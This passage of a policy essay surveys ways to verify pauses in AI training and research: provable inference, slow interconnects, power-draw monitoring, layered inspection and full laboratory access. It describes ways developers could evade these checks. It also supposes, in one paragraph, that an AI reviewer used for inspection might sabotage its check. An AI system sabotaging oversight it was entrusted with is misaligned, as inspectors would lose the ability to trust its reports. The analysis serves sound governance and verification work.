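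Proving a reply still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as producing it, so no developer could prove everything its models write, but a developer could prove a sample. If it committed to all its replies first and an outsider then picked one in a thousand at random, the proofs would add roughly 7 to 10 per cent to the chip time spent producing replies.

The guarantee also has gaps. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, to show that the protocol is sound. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. A suspicious rival would want its own experts to compare them. Some cryptographic proofs also reveal secrets. *Sable* (2026) presents another system for proving inference, which suits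 models whose weights are already public, because a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

FlashProve can show that a particular model produced a particular reply, but not whether the developer also ran other models without proofs, or why anyone wanted the reply. Anthropic says only that such proofs "could contribute to a toolkit" for verifying compliance with pacing rules.

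Zero-knowledge proofs might help with the limits on pretraining loss that OpenAI proposed. Measuring loss is a kind of inference, so a developer could, in principle, prove a model's loss on a public text without releasing the model. At FlashProve's speed, proving the loss on a million tokens would take one chip about two and a half hours. Rivals could then verify the reported loss, but they would still have to trust that the developer had tested its best model.

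Proofs of training runs are much further from being practical. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that laws based on training compute still rely on self-reporting because no technical method for verifying training exists. They add that recent analyses consider zero-knowledge proofs promising but impractical at frontier scale. If training carried the same overhead as FlashProve, which nobody has shown, proving a 35-day run would take the same chips nearly seven more years.

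### Connections too slow for training

It's also possible to make a forbidden training run impractical, so that nobody needs to look at the code. When thousands of chips train a model together, they have to combine their adjustments to the model after each step. For a model with 200 billion parameters, those adjustments take up about 400 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter. Chips that only run a finished model send and receive little more than text.

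Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A limit of one megabyte a second would let a group read and write about 250,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each. But sending the adjustments from one training step would take more than four days, making a large training run impractical because it needs many thousands of steps. An inspector would need to visit the site and keep watching the cables, but would learn almost nothing about the models. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, which makes it one of the more practical methods.

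Better ways of training over slow connections would weaken the limit. If a developer compressed the adjustments a hundredfold and sent them only once every hundred steps, the delay would average 40 seconds a step, which is slow but bearable. The limit also doesn't stop a group of 128 chips from training small models on its own.

Measuring electricity is another way to tell training from inference. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected this to be difficult if the owner was trying to deceive the inspectors. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by an AI chip and fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work (inference and idling). The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the stretches in which the chip was training, even when he disguised the training in five different ways. But if the owner secretly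 trains on the chip while the inspectors are recording what permitted work looks like, the model can later miss hidden training.

Inference-only verification would suit a pause on all training. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) warns against relying on it too heavily. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is harder, as Lui says, but it would let some training continue. Developers are more likely to accept that than a complete stop, and nothing Anthropic has promised so far would require it to stop all training.

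### Six layers

No method is good enough alone, so Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose combining several. They break the task into four questions. Did the declared work produce the declared models and outputs? Do those models, data and code have the properties the rules require? Does the declared work account for everything the known data centres did? Are there any hidden data centres? They describe six largely independent layers of evidence.

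| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of what they run | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters estimate the total work done, which must match the declared total | Checkers probably need trusted computers of their own |
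| Whistleblowers | Staff report breaches confidentially | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments spy | Outsiders can't easily check the evidence |

Each of the six layers could in theory work alone. Even if each one missed half of all cheats, all six together would miss only 1 in 64, provided that a cheat who escaped one layer was no more likely to escape the others.

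The first three layers aren't ready, and Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get around them until engineers make substantial progress. The other three rely on people (intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews) and need little preparation. On the same assumptions, they would together miss one cheat in eight. That would be enough for a rival that starts out 60 per cent sure that a developer is complying and needs to be 87.5 per cent sure, since it can tolerate a check that misses about one cheat in five. But a company has no intelligence agency, and whistleblowers and interviews alone would miss one cheat in four, leaving the rival 86 per cent sure. The real miss rate would probably be higher, because an employee loyal enough not to report a breach may also lie about it in an interview.

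Harack and colleagues give a similar timetable. They judge that rules on what data centres compute cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Governments would have to install verification hardware in data centres and set up a shared data centre for confidential checks. Some other agreements, such as pooling resources for a common project, can already be verified.

These estimates rest on the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that developers can train efficiently across scattered sites, that algorithms improve rapidly, and that a treaty must cover even secret military uses of AI. A promise between two commercial developers wouldn't have to cover such military uses, so it might be verifiable sooner.

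### Why research is harder to check than training

Research needs far fewer chips than a very large training run. Scher cites a study which found that developers could have come up with about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using fewer than eight H100 chips, or about 10²¹ operations in total. At typical speeds, eight chips would perform that many operations in less than four days. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

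Compute accounting can't rule out such experiments either. In the earlier example, a developer accounted for 95 per cent of its chips' time over 14 days, which was enough to rule out a large training run. The other 5 per cent could still have run about 2,400 research projects of this size. One of the slowly connected groups of 128 chips could finish such a project in under six hours.

Inspectors would also have to judge the purpose of each piece of work, which they don't need to do to check a limit of 10²⁶ operations. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people are left who might reveal what a developer is doing.

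Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so a developer cheating on a pause would eventually want to test its discoveries on a large cluster. Scher therefore suggests that inspectors, or an AI system working for them, review the code of training runs on monitored clusters for undeclared methods. A developer that had secretly accumulated better methods would then have trouble using them in large training runs, where they matter most.

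That is one of 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue. He considers whistleblowers, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed staff statements straightforward to set up. For the signed statements, perhaps five or more employees from different divisions would regularly attest that the company was doing no forbidden research. This method is cheap, but a skilled cheat could easily defeat it. The methods that check what chips are doing need the most development.

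For organizations that have declared themselves, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI reviewer could read all of a company's code and report to human inspectors only whether it had found a breach. This would protect secrets well if it worked, but the inspectors would need to know that the company had shown the reviewer everything, that nobody had tricked it, and that it wasn't sabotaging the check. In a dispute about whether AI is advancing too fast to control, people may also hesitate to rely on an AI's report.

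### Inspecting the whole laboratory

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments don't need to wait for any of this. Inspectors from the United States and China could work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk around, question staff, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but they couldn't change anything. Most AI companies already record much of this for their own purposes, so they would mainly have to share access. AI agents could search the records for suspicious work, and audits of chip makers would help find hidden projects.

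The main advantage of giving inspectors broad access is speed. Inspectors who can read an engineer's messages are also more likely to learn why the engineer ran an experiment. Scher and Thiergart accept that more access can often substitute for missing technology. However, this access reveals nearly all of the company's secrets. AI Frontiers considers that a small loss, because staff change jobs, companies circulate their discoveries internally, and foreign governments can bribe employees or hack the systems. It argues that a country that raced ahead would soon lose its secrets anyway.

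That may be true of a determined government, but it is much less true of an ordinary competitor, which can't lawfully bribe or hack anyone. Theft is also slower than having permission to read everything, and it gives a less complete picture. And if a government could steal enough to learn how a rival's models work, it could probably also steal enough to learn whether the rival had paused, so it would need inspectors less.

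AI Frontiers compares its plan with the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's nuclear warheads. The warheads were covered, so the inspectors learned how many a missile carried but not how they worked. An inspector who reads a laboratory's code, however, learns how its models work. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, inspecting a whole laboratory easily provides enough openness to catch cheating, but may well provide more than a country can safely accept.

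Letting a rival's staff read internal messages makes more sense as an emergency measure. If two governments came to believe that the next training run might be catastrophic, losing trade secrets would matter little to either. A company worried about its next product has no such reason to allow this, and competition law would probably forbid it. The company could instead give a neutral team the same access, which would amount to having embedded evaluators whose requests it had no right to refuse.

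### From states to companies

The technical papers mostly assume that a cheater has a government's resources and could tamper with chips in the factory, extract secret keys with laboratory equipment, or build a data centre inside a mountain. A company would find all of this harder. It buys its chips from someone else, often keeps them in someone else's building, and has employees who can resign and talk. Security features that wouldn't stop a government may therefore be good enough for verification between two American developers. Scher and Thiergart note that many of their methods would also work for domestic regulation.

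Companies also can't use some of the strongest verification methods, such as issuing search warrants, lawfully spying on one another or forcing a chip manufacturer to show its records. Scher guesses that a treaty would cut the effort going into forbidden research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but his treaty would make that research a crime. If a developer breaks a voluntary promise, its staff may risk only embarrassment.

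A check between an American developer and a Chinese one still has to withstand a state, so companies can't provide it by themselves.

### What Anthropic could prove today

Anthropic could already prove when each of its 14-day waits began. It would publish a fingerprint of a new model's weights on the day training finished. When staff later began using the model for research, an evaluator would check that the model's fingerprint matched the published one. A match would show that Anthropic hadn't shortened the wait by claiming to have finished training earlier than it did.

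The fingerprint wouldn't show whether anyone had used the model, or an earlier snapshot of it, during the 14 days. Anthropic could also log the fingerprint of the model each job used, seal the log every day, and let evaluators open a random sample of entries. They could then confirm that the research jobs in the sample listed an older model. They would have to trust that the log was accurate and complete, though invoices for rented chips and signed statements from staff would make a large omission riskier.

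A proof like FlashProve's could replace some of that trust by showing that an older model produced a given result. Anthropic hasn't shown that the system works on Claude. FlashProve's tests used requests of about a thousand tokens, whereas an AI agent working on a research problem may use hundreds of thousands. A valid proof could also cover a forbidden experiment that staff had labelled as safety work, so someone would still have to read the job and decide what it was for.

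Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model, which Parekh says will last at least six weeks, would be easier to check. Pretraining a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, so evaluators with access to the clusters' schedules and electricity records could probably confirm the delay while it lasted. They couldn't rule out a run on chips they didn't know about or confirm why Anthropic had waited.

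If Anthropic begins publishing daily fingerprints of its logs in December, an evaluator who arrives in 2028 can at least check that nobody has since changed this winter's entries.
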